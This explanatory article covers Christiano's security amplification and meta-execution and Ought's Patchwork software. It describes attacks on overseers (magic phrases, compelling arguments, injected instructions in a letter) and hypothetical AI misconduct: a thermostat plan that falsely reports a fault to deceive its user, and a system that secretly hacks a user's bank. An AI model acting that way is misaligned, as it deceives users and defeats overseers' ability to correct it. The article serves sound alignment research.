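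In meta-execution, workers try to understand a step before anyone takes it, whereas in reflection they analyse it afterwards. Both turn part of the computation into data behind a pointer for other workers to analyse, but the timing matters if an input might be harmful. Reflection could reveal that a worker started to behave strangely after reading a certain paragraph, which would help the group discard that worker's answer, but the worker may already have passed the paragraph on. Meta-execution could let the group deal with the paragraph without anyone reading it whole, but the group has to do the extra work for every input, including the harmless ones.

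Ought was unsure whether reflection would work. Workers who see only small parts of a large computation may struggle to understand it for the same reasons they struggle with other hard problems. If they could reason well about large computations, they could find out why the group fails at other tasks and fix it, but they may have to fix those failures first. Meta-execution has a similar difficulty, because the group has to plan a sensible response to an input that no member has read in full.

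## Why might hidden content make an overseer harder to manipulate?

An attacker who writes to an ordinary overseer controls every word the overseer reads. In meta-execution the attacker still controls the input, but most workers never see any of its wording. They read questions and answers that other workers wrote, such as "carry out #12 on #13 and #14" in the five-word request. Christiano based his October 2016 argument for the scheme's security on this difference.

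The input and the choices of earlier workers together determine what such a worker sees. The earlier workers decide what to open, how to describe it and what to pass on. They want the group to handle every input, so they try not to write anything that would trigger a weakness in another copy. To corrupt a later worker, an attacker has to get something harmful past all those choices, which should be harder than putting it in a letter the worker reads directly. The workers who open the smallest pieces of the input do read the attacker's own words, but only a word or a few characters at a time.

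To test this, Christiano looked for an obstruction, meaning a type of weakness that doesn't become much harder to exploit after a round of amplification. One obstruction would be enough to defeat the method, however many rounds people ran. He worked through three candidates, and warned that he couldn't argue convincingly that meta-execution would deal with any of them. (He later concluded that meta-execution can't provide security on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible.)

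### A magic phrase

Suppose an agent fails badly whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire", and nobody, including the agent, knows this. The example stands for any weakness that depends on exact wording. In Christiano's harder version, the agent also fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. Showing it the letters one at a time then doesn't protect it, because after "not playing so" it might guess the rest and fail.

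Suppose a group of these agents receives the message "Tom is not playing solitaire". They start with "the sentence with list of words #1", and a different copy looks at each word. Other copies use their answers to represent the meaning as "the assertion that #1 satisfies property #2". Here #2 points to "does not satisfy property #3", #3 points to "is currently performing action #4", and #4 leads to the card game. A copy can read any one of these lines without seeing the original message, and has little reason to guess it.

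Workers still write a great deal themselves, so they may write the dangerous phrase by accident. If someone needs to know whether Tom can take a phone call, a worker might well ask "Is a person who is not playing solitaire free to talk?" Workers can't avoid the phrase on purpose, since nobody knows it is dangerous. Christiano suggested that they vary their wording at random. If a worker picks from a thousand equally good ways of putting the question, and only one contains the phrase, the risk is one in a thousand. An attacker then gains little by including the phrase, and has to engineer a situation in which workers are likely to write it themselves despite their efforts to be unpredictable.

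A large computation may contain many thousands of such questions, so at that rate the phrase would turn up somewhere by accident. Christiano would leave these accidents to reliability amplification, the voting scheme described earlier. If three copies each word the question independently, two or more of them will use the phrase only about three times in a million. Random wording helps because a text that would otherwise corrupt every copy instead corrupts each one rarely and independently, which voting can handle.

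This only works if the phrase is unusual. If the agent failed whenever it read "one more", workers would keep writing it however much they varied their wording. Christiano thought it fair to give up in that case, because the starting agent isn't secure enough to amplify. He also ruled out making the group capable enough to discover the phrase and learn to avoid it, since that doesn't help a weak agent.

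Taking a thousand-word message apart word by word seems to require an enormous amount of work, so Christiano planned to spread the work over several rounds. In one round, workers split the message into sentences and read each sentence whole. In another, the reader of a sentence is itself a group, which splits the sentence into words. The smaller the task, the more carefully a group can do it.

### An unreasonably compelling argument

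Rewording a text does not help when the danger lies in its meaning. Christiano's second case is an agent whose beliefs usually become more accurate when it hears a human argument. The agent must now judge arguments from something far more capable than a human. Some of these may be convincing without giving any good reason to believe the conclusion, and in the extreme case they could lead the agent to accept almost any position.

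Someone eventually has to judge the argument, so meta-execution helps only if workers have a more abstract way to do it than opening everything and consulting their intuition. They have to work out how to answer "does #3 follow from #1 and #2?" while most of the content stays closed. Christiano believed that people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than direct reading, and more accurate. But he considered this mostly an empirical question that people could investigate without waiting for powerful AI. He suggested two experiments. One would test whether people judge arguments at least as well through pointers as by reading them. In the other, researchers would pick a simple idea and test whether a person could make decisions through meta-execution without ever encountering it, even when someone had designed the inputs to put it in front of them.

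Christiano argues that an evaluation has gone wrong if a person who fully understood how it worked would not think it should have persuaded them. Suppose you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly, knowing where it came from, and end up believing X. You may as well believe X now. But if you learn that you will end up believing X because the speaker is going to keep you awake for two days, you have no reason to accept it. An overseer can apply the same test to an abstract outline of the reasoning, with lines such as "I concluded that #3 followed from #1 and #2", by asking whether those steps should convince anyone.

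If the outline still looks convincing but the conclusion is wrong, the fault could be inside one of the steps. For example, a worker may have asked whether #3 follows and got the answer "yes" only because something in the text behind the pointers was misleading. Another round of amplification can break that step down, much as it breaks a sentence into words. The overseer could also have misjudged the outline itself, in which case another group can look at an outline of how the overseer judged it.

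This second possibility worried Christiano more. An attacker might find an argument that convinces the overseer, still convinces when the overseer looks at an outline of the evaluation, and keeps convincing at every level above that. He called this a fixed point, the mathematical term for something that an operation leaves unchanged. If one exists, attacking the group can't become harder than finding that argument, no matter how many rounds people run.

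He had a hard time thinking of a plainly wrong argument that looks right at every level, and wasn't sure that one would count as an attack. An overseer who approves of the reasoning at every level has, in some sense, been convinced for reasons they endorse. For example, an AI system might give good advice for years and then recommend that engineers put it in charge of the power grid. In outline, a reliable source recommends something, so the engineers should probably do it. That looks reasonable, and so does the general habit of trusting sources with good records. If the system gave good advice only to earn this trust, the overseer won't see this at any level of the outline. But a careful person who read everything could easily make the same mistake, so it isn't clear that meta-execution is at fault.

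The conspiracy arguments described earlier, which used only accurate facts, may be a more realistic test. An outline could help here because a worker who sees only "six facts support #1" can ask what the evidence against #1 would look like, without the vivid details that make the six facts feel decisive. This only helps if someone thinks to ask. Christiano expected a more mundane failure than the fixed point, in which workers might be unable to evaluate arguments this way and would have to go back to reading them.

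### An intuition that nobody can take apart

Some judgments have no steps to put in an outline. A person can hear a question in twenty seconds and answer it immediately without being able to say where the answer came from. Most of these intuitions may be sound, but a few are badly unreliable. Christiano's example is someone who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics, and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could build a case that depends entirely on one such question.

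The group can't examine how a reaction was produced, but it can change how it uses the reaction. Workers can ask many copies the same question with the details varied at random, which exposes reactions that depend on one particular formulation. They can also ask a range of similar questions and draw conclusions from the pattern of answers. Other workers can examine the subject of the question through pointers and look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable there. Whoever uses the answer can treat it only as evidence. If a copy considers some case and comes to think X is extraordinarily important, that is informative, but it doesn't settle whether to do X.

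Christiano again wondered on what grounds anyone would call an intuition a vulnerability if it survives all of this. That reply is weaker here than it was for arguments. In a well-known optical illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. This happens in any colour and at any size, so people would get a thousand variations wrong, and they know about the mistake only because they can use a ruler. The group may well have some equivalent of the ruler for a factual question, but for a moral one it may have only other intuitions.

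### Complexity as rarity

Christiano returned to the problem in *Universality and Security Amplification* and tried to quantify the argument. He used "query" for anything someone can ask over a text channel, including a long conversation. Suppose a measure k gives the complexity of every query. The simplest query that works as an attack on an individual has complexity kᴬ. The foundational queries, which are too simple to split further, have complexity k⁰.

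The argument needs k⁰ to be below kᴬ, so that the foundational queries are safe. It also needs workers to be able to split every query above k⁰ into strictly simpler ones. If both conditions hold and an attacker sends the group a query of complexity kᴬ, each worker sees only pieces simpler than kᴬ, and by definition no such piece is an attack. So the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. People can then build a group whose members are groups, and repeat this until any remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find in practice. (All of this assumes that a group of cooperative workers is itself cooperative, which is a separate problem.)

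To define k, Christiano imagined someone asking him to pick a query at random. He could do this in many ways, provided that none of them was actively malicious. He might type random letters, ask about something that had happened to him, or divide all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose among them. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he ends up with the query Q. Then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

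With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A query that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Complexity in this sense depends on how rare a query is and only loosely on its length. "What time is it in Tokyo?" is almost certainly simpler than eight random letters. If the simplest attack has complexity k, finding it will take about 2ᵏ draws from µ.

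A worker who varies the wording at random doesn't produce a single query, so Christiano extended the measure to probability distributions. If η(Q) is the chance that the worker writes Q, the complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries. For example, a worker might choose evenly among a thousand questions that each have a probability of one in a million under µ. Each question has a complexity of about 20 bits, but the distribution has a complexity of only about 10, since η exceeds µ by a factor of a thousand. By this measure, randomising makes what the next worker sees simpler. Christiano also considered a smoothed version, which takes the simplest distribution within a small distance ε of η and so ignores outcomes too unlikely to matter.

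### When a sub-query is simpler than its parent

In defining µ, Christiano supposed that half the time he would draw a random query and then pick a random one of the sub-queries that come up in answering it. A sub-query that arises from many parent queries therefore gets a high probability, and so a low complexity.

Take the sub-query "When did #1 happen?" and call it Q′. It might have come from "Was #1 a cause of the Great Depression?", from "Was #1 a consequence of the Spanish flu?", or from any number of other questions. Call these possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that answering each one involves N sub-queries. To reach Q′ by way of the parent Qᵢ, Christiano has to choose this strategy (probability ½), draw Qᵢ (probability µ(Qᵢ)), and then pick Q′ from its N sub-queries (probability 1/N). Adding up over all the parents gives

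µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The left side is larger because other strategies can also lead to Q′. The sub-query Q′ is simpler than its actual parent, Q, if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this as long as µ(Q) is no more than Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N, meaning that Q accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the possible parents. Someone who saw only Q′ would then have at most one chance in 2N of guessing Q. With N = 16, that is one chance in 32, so the sub-query has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent (32 = 2⁵).

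Suppose N is 16 and every possible parent has a probability of one in a million. If there are a hundred possible parents, µ(Q′) is more than 100/32 in a million, or about three in a million, so Q′ is at least 1.6 bits simpler than Q. If there are only ten, the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.3 in a million, which is less than µ(Q), so it doesn't guarantee that Q′ is simpler than Q.

Closed pointers discard this kind of information well. The question "Does #3 follow from #1 and #2?" could come from almost any argument. A sub-query that quotes a distinctive paragraph has few possible parent queries, and it may be no simpler than the original. Meta-execution's standard opening question is the extreme case because every input leads to it.

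The 5 bits are enough to make a sub-query simpler, but they aren't always necessary. People may think of Q′ without going through any parent, which also raises µ(Q′). It also helps if the parent was partly random, because more queries could then have been the parent.

If every split made the pieces at least one bit simpler, an attack on the group would have to be at least one bit more complex than an attack on a member, which would double the number of draws an attacker needs. Twenty rounds of splitting would multiply that number by about a million, the kind of growth Christiano had asked for in 2016. But the derivation only describes a good split, and doesn't show that workers can find one for every query. A worker who has to decide whether two clauses of a particular contract conflict must at some point read something specific to those clauses, and few other queries would require reading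 the same thing.

Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected that people could improve on it. One problem is that nobody can calculate µ, which depends on one person's imagined habits. Another is that the measure leaves out skill, since a clever attacker may be able to write a rare query directly instead of drawing at random until it appears. This doesn't matter below kᴬ, where there are no attacks to find, but above it 2ᵏ draws may greatly overstate the attacker's work.

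He thought a better version would probably involve small-set expansion, a property of graphs. The graph here would have a line from each sub-question to every question that could lead to it. In a small-set expander, any small group of points has many lines leading out of it, so a handful of sub-questions could have come from a much larger range of questions. Workers then couldn't get stuck in a small part of the graph where each sub-question reveals the question it came from.

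### How little a worker may see

Even with the right measure, someone would have to decide how complex a query can be before it becomes dangerous. Christiano considered a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who knows about every danger anyone has thought of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack on such a person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between the attacks would start. The two figures are about 27 and 100 bits.

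People could check the lower figure. Christiano estimated that a person who made up a new query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year. A ten-person red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would therefore need 50 years to produce a hundred million. But he suspected that even slightly selective testers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing would. If the true factor is 50, the team would need only a year. He would have been surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and thought that if they did, people could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

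This kind of search can miss queries. A query with a probability of one in a hundred million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a hundred million draws, and reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as many draws. The ten testers could not cover the higher figure of 10³⁰ queries, which would take them about 5 × 10²⁰ years even with the full factor of 1,000.

Limiting the complexity of queries also limits how many different queries a worker can see. Probabilities add up to one, so at most a hundred million queries can each have a probability of one in a hundred million or more. An overseer who accepts only those queries is a low-bandwidth overseer. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* treats Christiano's two figures as possible sizes for the set of allowed inputs and, like the table here, converts them into familiar amounts.

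| What the worker sees | Bits for each item | Items allowed by 10⁸ inputs | Items allowed by 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 | 21 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7 |
| English words, taking account only of how common each one is | 11.8 | 2 | 8 |
| English words in connected text | about 4.5 | about 6 | about 22 |

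So even the larger set, which Christiano considered unsafe, wouldn't cover every five-by-five-pixel image. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives a more generous range for typical English, 10 to 38 words, but these figures appear to be letters mislabelled as words. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated from word frequencies that an English word carries 11.82 bits on average, or 2.62 bits per letter. Dividing 27 and 100 bits by 2.62 gives about 10 and 38 letters.

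Connected text is more predictable than word frequencies suggest. Shannon had a person guess passages from a book one letter at a time. Knowing the previous 100 letters, the person guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100. Without any context, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. From results like these, Shannon estimated that ordinary prose carries only about one bit per letter. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a version of Meta's Llama predicted 925 short stories. They found about 3.7 bits per token, the unit of text that a model reads. A token is three or four characters long, so this is roughly one bit per character. The last row of the table uses one bit per letter, which is probably too low because a worker's text arrives with little context to make it predictable.

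These amounts apply to arbitrary content, but the allowed set could also include longer texts that are common. "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" is twelve words long, but its complexity is close to zero because the program uses it for every input. A worker could therefore see a long standard question with only a word or two specific to the case. The limit has to cover the whole workspace, including replies, because a corrupted copy could otherwise send an attack in its answer.

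Meta-execution doesn't itself limit how much each worker sees, so a high-bandwidth overseer can use it too. But the numerical argument works only if what each worker sees is less complex than the simplest attack. Christiano thought it might be possible to do without the limit by accepting that the overseer has weaknesses and training the distilled model to behave acceptably even on the worst inputs.

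### Replacing the overseer with a table

Once the set of inputs is finite, a lookup table can replace the live overseer. People could go through every workspace that a worker might see and record what the overseer does in each. One row might contain "What is the length of list #1?" with nothing else in the workspace, and the action of asking "Is #1 empty?" If the overseer varies its wording at random, the row can hold several actions for a program to choose from. At 100 bytes a row, a table of a hundred million rows takes up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 queries a year, 500 people could fill it in within one year. A table with 10³⁰ rows would be too large to build, but a person could still follow the rules it would contain.

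*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses this equivalence to test people's optimism about low-bandwidth overseers. Anyone who doubts that many calls to a fixed table could accomplish some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could, because the two behave identically. An overseer's common sense matters only if it shows up in their responses to a few words at a time. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason in small steps, and the AI system would learn those steps rather than human reasoning as a whole.

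The table is attractive for security because people can inspect and correct its rows before anyone uses it, and no argument can change a row afterwards. An attacker can influence only which rows the group uses and in what order. An attack on an individual overseer becomes a bad row, which people can look for. Good rows can still combine into a harmful computation, so the table protects the workers but not necessarily the group.

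Someone still has to produce good rows, which may be too hard for unaided people. A reader of *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggested a hybrid in which high-bandwidth overseers design the low-bandwidth one or even replace it. They would be exposed to fewer inputs, and for less time, than if they ran the whole system. Another reader objected that an input could corrupt the high-bandwidth group and lead it to deliver a design containing the attack, which would then corrupt the people who checked it. The reply was that a smaller group might avoid attacks. To illustrate, a tree of 10²⁰ overseers might almost certainly encounter an attack, while a tree of 10¹⁵ might avoid one and still be large enough to produce a good design. The hybrid depends on some size being both safe and sufficient.

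## What can go wrong when no single overseer sees the whole?

Even if the defence works and no worker reads anything that corrupts them, the group can still behave badly, because its behaviour depends on how the workers' contributions fit together, which none of them sees. Christiano accepted this in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a forum post in which Wei Dai doubts whether Christiano's approach can work with small inputs. Christiano wrote that a giant organisation made of aligned agents, meaning agents that try to do what the user wants, can be unaligned. He thought the same was true of one well-meaning person who carries out a long computation.

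Another forum writer imagined people who each do the job of a single logic gate, the basic component of a computer chip. No gate does anything dangerous on its own, but a computer made of them can run a virus.

### Harmful plans from innocent questions

In Christiano's example, a worker asks "What does the user want?" and gets back #1, a pointer to a description of the user's values. The worker then asks "What behaviour is best according to #1?" Honest answers to these two harmless-looking questions can together produce a plan that works against the user.

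But #1 is only a guess. Say the user has asked for a lower electricity bill, and #1 describes someone who wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the house at 18 degrees, but omits that they like to turn the heating up when guests come. Judged by #1, the main obstacle is the user turning up the thermostat, so a plan that locks the thermostat does well. A plan that also falsely reports a fault does even better, because a user who knew the truth would unlock it. The search for the best behaviour has led to deception, even though nobody in the group intended it.

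The researcher William Saunders asked whether a sufficiently good model of the user, or a less thorough search, would make the second question safe. He thought the danger might arise when the workers who answer it know more about the user than those who wrote #1. They could then predict that the user would object to #1, and plan around the objection. Christiano replied that the question would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild optimisation, and admitted that his original example had been sloppy. The two questions work well for predicting which action the user would judge best, but badly for deciding what to do. To decide, the worker should ask "Given that my best guess about the user's values is #1, what should I do?"

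From this wording, the next worker knows that #1 is a guess, so it makes sense to find out more before acting. A worker asked only for the best plan according to #1 would have no reason to check with anyone. Christiano added that putting some uncertainty into #1 isn't enough. The group also has to represent the fact that #1 is supposed to describe the user's values, or it won't know what would count as better information about them.

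The security argument favours sub-questions that reveal little about where they came from, but workers may need that context to answer well. "What behaviour is best according to #1?" reveals very little, since #1 could describe a person's wishes or the rules of chess. A ruthless search is fine for chess, but if #1 describes a person's wishes, the worker may need to leave room for somebody to object. A worker who can't tell which case applies doesn't know whether to do so.

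Later questions need the same care. Christiano would have workers ask for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, rather than just the fastest way, or weigh the pros and cons of each method as they devise it. A worker who reasons backwards from a goal and arrives at "make sure this person can't stop me" should notice that the step is bad. Christiano thought a group could probably do all its searching this way, but he wasn't sure, and he expected it to need a larger tree for the same performance.

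Christiano didn't count every harmful action as incorrigible. Dai gave the example of an AI system that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid and the user could recover from. In his view, the system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it. Saunders thought instead that the system had gone wrong by optimising a rough model of the user's morals too hard, and that it could have known this was risky without understanding those morals any better.

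### Patterns that spread

Christiano also worries about how ideas spread between workers, which can cause problems even if no one asks a bad question. Workers pass around plans, definitions and advice, and they reuse some more than others. If each worker who receives a piece of advice passes it on to 1.1 others on average, one copy leads to nearly 14,000 new copies at the hundredth step. Advice that ends with "and tell anyone you consult to do the same" will spread further than equally good advice without that line.

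Christiano feared that this kind of selection could produce patterns that are powerful and incorrigible, and that steer the group towards particular outcomes. A piece of text can have this effect because workers carry out the plans they receive. A plan that includes steps for getting itself chosen again can behave as if it had a goal, even if every worker who follows it is sensible and means well.

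Christiano thought people could probably deal with this by applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups. Three groups can vote on a decision, just as three workers can, and a group can serve as one worker in a larger group. Voting would help if a harmful pattern took hold in one group by chance, but not if something about the task favoured the pattern, because all three groups would then tend to develop it. He didn't work out a procedure for either case. He thought the biggest gap was a lack of tools for analysing these patterns, and that better tools might reveal further problems.

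### Mistakes in the decomposition

Splitting a task into sub-questions is a lot like writing a program, so overseers can make mistakes as programmers do. A reader raised this in a forum exchange with Christiano about distillation by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns to produce those the overseer scores highly. This search also tends to find the overseer's flaws. If one output in a million exploits a flaw, a random search through ten million will almost certainly find such an output.

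Christiano said that restraining the training might help but would be tricky, for example by keeping the model close to one that only tries to imitate the overseer. He thought the flaws needed fixing anyway, because a competitive system must be able to search for the highest-scoring action in use, and because amplification itself involves a lot of optimisation. The reader thought a search run by the overseer would probably be safer than one run by the training algorithm. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many candidates to try and which kinds to avoid, whereas the training algorithm applies the same limits everywhere.

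Christiano said he mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification. The reader had already assumed he would use it, and was worried about flaws that meta-execution itself introduces. The objection is serious because security amplification is meant to make workers harder to corrupt, and a badly designed set of questions can do harm without corrupting anyone.

A mistake of this kind can also give control to whoever writes the input. In the five-word request, workers turned the user's text into an instruction and carried it out, as the user wanted. But the user might ask for a summary of a letter that contains the words "Please add two and three". If the workers forget that these words belong to the letter, they will add the numbers. A longer letter could contain a whole program, and workers with pointers can run any program.

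When Christiano offered prizes for criticisms of his approach in 2018, one entrant made a similar argument, suspecting that any group useful enough to answer general questions could also be made to run arbitrary programs. The entrant compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack on ordinary software in which the attacker makes the computer run fragments of its existing code in an order the attacker chooses, without adding any code. Someone attacking a lookup table could try the same thing with its rows.

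The comparison doesn't prove that every such group is exploitable. A word processor runs on a machine that can run any program, but typing a letter into it doesn't normally run anything. An attacker needs a flaw in the program, though large programs usually have some. Saunders added that small workspaces may make these attacks harder to notice, because a worker who sees a few words can't tell that the whole input is a program. The group might then be less secure even though each worker is more secure.

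### Finding the mistake afterwards

If the group that counted three essays had answered 4, someone could find the error by checking fourteen workers' steps, each of which has a clear right answer. Most tasks are harder to check. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai asked what would happen if a customer sent back a bad translation. In the example, the original sentence had two possible meanings, and the target language forced the group to choose one. Two large trees of workers each estimated the likelihood of one meaning, and the group chose the wrong one. It isn't clear which worker, if any, made a mistake.

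A programmer with the same problem could check whether each intermediate result seemed sensible as language. Dai didn't think workers could do this, since none of them can apply their full sense of the language to the sentence. Neural networks don't need anyone to make that judgment, because their standard training method, backpropagation, calculates how changing each connection would affect the error.

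Saunders suggested an equivalent for trees of workers. The process would start from a question with a known right answer and work out how each reply used in answering it should have been different. It would then do the same for the questions behind those replies, and so on down the tree. Each question needs only one visit, so a pass would take about as much work as the original computation. Dai pointed out that the fault might lie in how a worker combined good replies, and that several different changes might fix the same error. Saunders proposed storing the method for each step as data so that the process could change it too. He also proposed adjusting all the replies at once, then correcting any new problems on the next pass. He conceded that this could be harder than in a neural network. Words don't allow small adjustments as numbers do, and trying every combination of changes would take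 exponentially long.

Running several copies with different random choices would catch some errors, but not those that all workers share. If linguists are wrong about some concept, everyone who learned it from them will be wrong too.

Christiano didn't expect to trace errors like this. He would add each failure to a collection of past experience and rely on the group to consider it in later decisions. Saunders illustrated the idea with a group that breaks a vase because the worker who looked up vases found nothing about them. After someone complains, the group records that vases are breakable, and the next lookup returns a warning. But someone still has to work out that this was the missing fact, and Saunders and Dai weren't sure that workers who each understood so little of the original decision could do so in a reasonable time.

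The group could also try many different trees and keep the ones that give good results. Christiano called this "scary business", because it brings back all the normal problems of machine learning. A tree chosen only for its results may achieve them in ways nobody intended. He later said that some trial and error was unavoidable. For example, if someone hides a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box and shows you only its inputs and outputs, at some point you have to guess and check.

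### How far the remedies go

Ought's idea of reflection, in which workers examine the tree of workspaces afterwards, could help with several of these problems. Workers could search the tree for questions that ask for the best behaviour according to a pointer, or for a phrase that appears in suspiciously many workspaces. But Ought didn't know whether workers could understand a large tree, and its later software, Patchwork, has only a limited form of reflection.

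Saunders pointed out that overseers can prepare for as long as they like, even if they see little while working. People could train them in AI safety, give them a manual with a checklist for behaving corrigibly, and have a red team look for questions that lead them into mistakes. The manual could easily include Christiano's advice about the user's values. Dai objected that for harder skills, such as noticing that a request is ambiguous, the instructions would have to be so explicit that a computer could follow them without any overseers. Christiano replied that amplification would still be useful, because it could turn an algorithm that works but is too slow to be practical into a competitive one. He also thought that people working with small inputs could do much more than hand-written code.

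A manual can cover only the dangers that someone understands. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might already be able to avoid the harmful kinds of optimisation. But he was optimistic about this only because he expected progress on a theory of which kinds make a group incorrigible. He didn't have that theory, or even a simple definition of corrigibility, though he suspected a precise one existed.

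One reader suggested an experiment in which a malicious expert recommends deceptive or power-seeking actions in a simulated environment, and a group using meta-execution has to detect every such action. The reply was that Ought had no plans to run it.

### Christiano's change of mind

In an October 2016 post, Christiano called meta-execution a plausible approach to security amplification. He later added a note that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work", though he still found the basic approach plausible. He didn't date the note or give a reason in it. It appears in the copy of the post the Alignment Forum republished in early February 2019, but he could have added it before or after that.

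One possible reason is the problem with the user's values. When he described that problem, he said that workers would need to be sensible and also know which kinds of optimisation to avoid. Meta-execution doesn't give them that knowledge. But he didn't make this connection in the note, and may have had something else in mind, such as the abilities that people lose when their work is split into small pieces.

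A reader later asked why people rarely discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more, having found only one passing mention of either on LessWrong in three years. Another replied that both sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy itself might not behave well.

### Weaknesses that come from training

Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human overseer. It doesn't remove weaknesses that training introduces, or any limits on the model's ability to learn or represent secure behaviour. Christiano said in 2016 that the trained model would at best be as secure as the learning algorithm. For example, people might fill in a table of a hundred million rows without a mistake and train a model to reproduce it. If the model got one row in a million wrong, it would introduce a hundred errors, and the workers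 in the next round would be copies of that model.

Security amplification also cannot protect an overseer from the model that the overseer is training. Distillation needs what Christiano called informed oversight, meaning that the overseer understands the model's behaviour well enough to judge it. So people need to solve informed oversight before they can safely use the method for many rounds.

A commenter on the 2018 prize competition argued that even the first round of training might not preserve alignment in extreme situations, which are hard to test but matter most for a powerful system. Christiano's main concern was also whether the model would remain corrigible in such situations. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, though this was far from certain. He was even less confident that training techniques could prevent catastrophic failures when the model faced situations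 unlike those in its training.

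## How were pointers built into factored-cognition software?

Christiano and Ought wrote several programs in which a person acts as a worker, reading a small workspace and typing commands. Christiano wrote dwimmer and ALBA, and Ought wrote Patchwork, Affable and Mosaic, all in 2018. All five let the user pass on data without reading it, but only ALBA implements full meta-execution. Ought wanted pointers so that workers could handle large objects and software could reuse the workers' decisions. Its tools did both well but offered little protection against harmful text.

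### dwimmer and ALBA

Christiano's dwimmer, in the repository paulfchristiano/dwimmer, is a command-line program written in Go that uses named variables as pointers. A worker can type `view x` to display the data that x refers to, or pass x on without looking at it by asking a question such as "What is the list formed by repeating each element of x 4 times?" Each answer comes with a channel for follow-up questions, which works much like the agent pointers described earlier.

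The program starts with almost no rules for answering questions. The user has to supply the commands, and the program stores these choices in a database as rules for later use. Christiano also gave *dwimmer* users a way to fix bad rules. For example, `correct 7` deletes the rule that produced input number 7 and prompts the user for a better command. He called the program a rough prototype and warned that he would probably discard other people's contributions.

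ALBA, in paulfchristiano/alba, is more ambitious. Christiano wrote it to pin down exactly how his training scheme would work, using stand-ins for the powerful learning algorithms it needs. He said that the system had deal-breaking problems and definitely wouldn't be aligned if someone used it with powerful AI. One version runs because it replaces the learning algorithm with a memoizer, which records what an agent does in each situation and consults the agent only when a situation is new. Christiano wrote that this version would work, but that it would be hard to get it to do anything.

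ALBA's amplification step is Meta(HCH(A)), so a person can try meta-execution by playing A. They give the program some text, such as "this is a test", and decide, one command at a time, what an agent given this text should do. The program is awkward to use because the user can't write numbers and can easily type 5 when they mean #5. Christiano's instructions also include a command that erases all stored decisions, but no way to correct just one.

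The part of ALBA that implements HCH is very similar to an interpreter Christiano had already written (apparently dwimmer), though he didn't reuse its code. Ought ported parts of ALBA to JavaScript, keeping the commands for asking, replying and opening pointers.

### What a Patchwork user sees

Ben Weinstein-Raun, a contractor for Ought, built Patchwork as a command-line program in Python. Ought's existing web app, Mosaic, couldn't automate anything. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes Patchwork as a way to develop better foundations for Mosaic's next version, including support for several users and extensive automation. *Patchwork*, Ought's documentation in the repository oughtinc/patchwork, calls the program a test bed for HCH.

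Patchwork shows the user one context at a time. A context can include the question, a scratchpad for notes, the sub-questions asked so far, and a pointer to an earlier version of the workspace. By default, the user can read the question, notes and sub-questions, but the answers to the sub-questions are locked, which is Patchwork's word for a closed pointer. The workspaces where other workers produced those answers are also locked.

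A locked pointer appears as a dollar sign and a label, such as `$12`. The first sub-question's answer is `$a1`, and the workspace behind that answer is `$w1`. Once the user unlocks a pointer, its label and text appear together in square brackets, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`.

The user can take four actions. `ask` poses a sub-question, `scratch` replaces the notes, `unlock` opens a pointer, and `reply` answers the question. As in the earlier examples, brackets in a question or a reply create a pointer for the recipient.

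In ALBA, a worker who asks a question immediately sees the top line of the reply. In Patchwork, the whole reply stays locked until the worker opens it, so a corrupted worker's reply can't affect an asker who passes it on without opening it. Ought's reason for locking replies was different. It wanted workers to be able to use answers before they exist. Patchwork doesn't hide questions the way meta-execution does, so workers have no such protection from the questions they receive.

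### Is this list sorted?

Ought demonstrated Patchwork's automation by asking whether a list is sorted. A list in Patchwork has a first item and a remainder, each in brackets, and empty brackets stand for the empty list. The list a, b, c is `[ [a] [ [b] [ [c] [] ] ] ]`, with spaces added here for legibility.

The table shows one way in which a worker could answer the question.

| What the worker sees | What the worker types |
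|---|---|
| is the list `$1` sorted? | `unlock $1` |
| is the list `[$1: $2 $3]` sorted? | `unlock $3` |
| is the list `[$1: $2 [$3: $4 $5] ]` sorted? | `ask is $2 no later than $4 in the alphabet?` |
| The same, with the sub-question and its locked answer, `$a1` | `ask is the list $3 sorted?` |
| The same, with another sub-question and `$a2` | `ask are $a1 and $a2 both yes?` |
| The same, with another sub-question and `$a3` | `unlock $a3` |
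| The same, with `[$a3: yes]` in place of `$a3` | `reply yes` |

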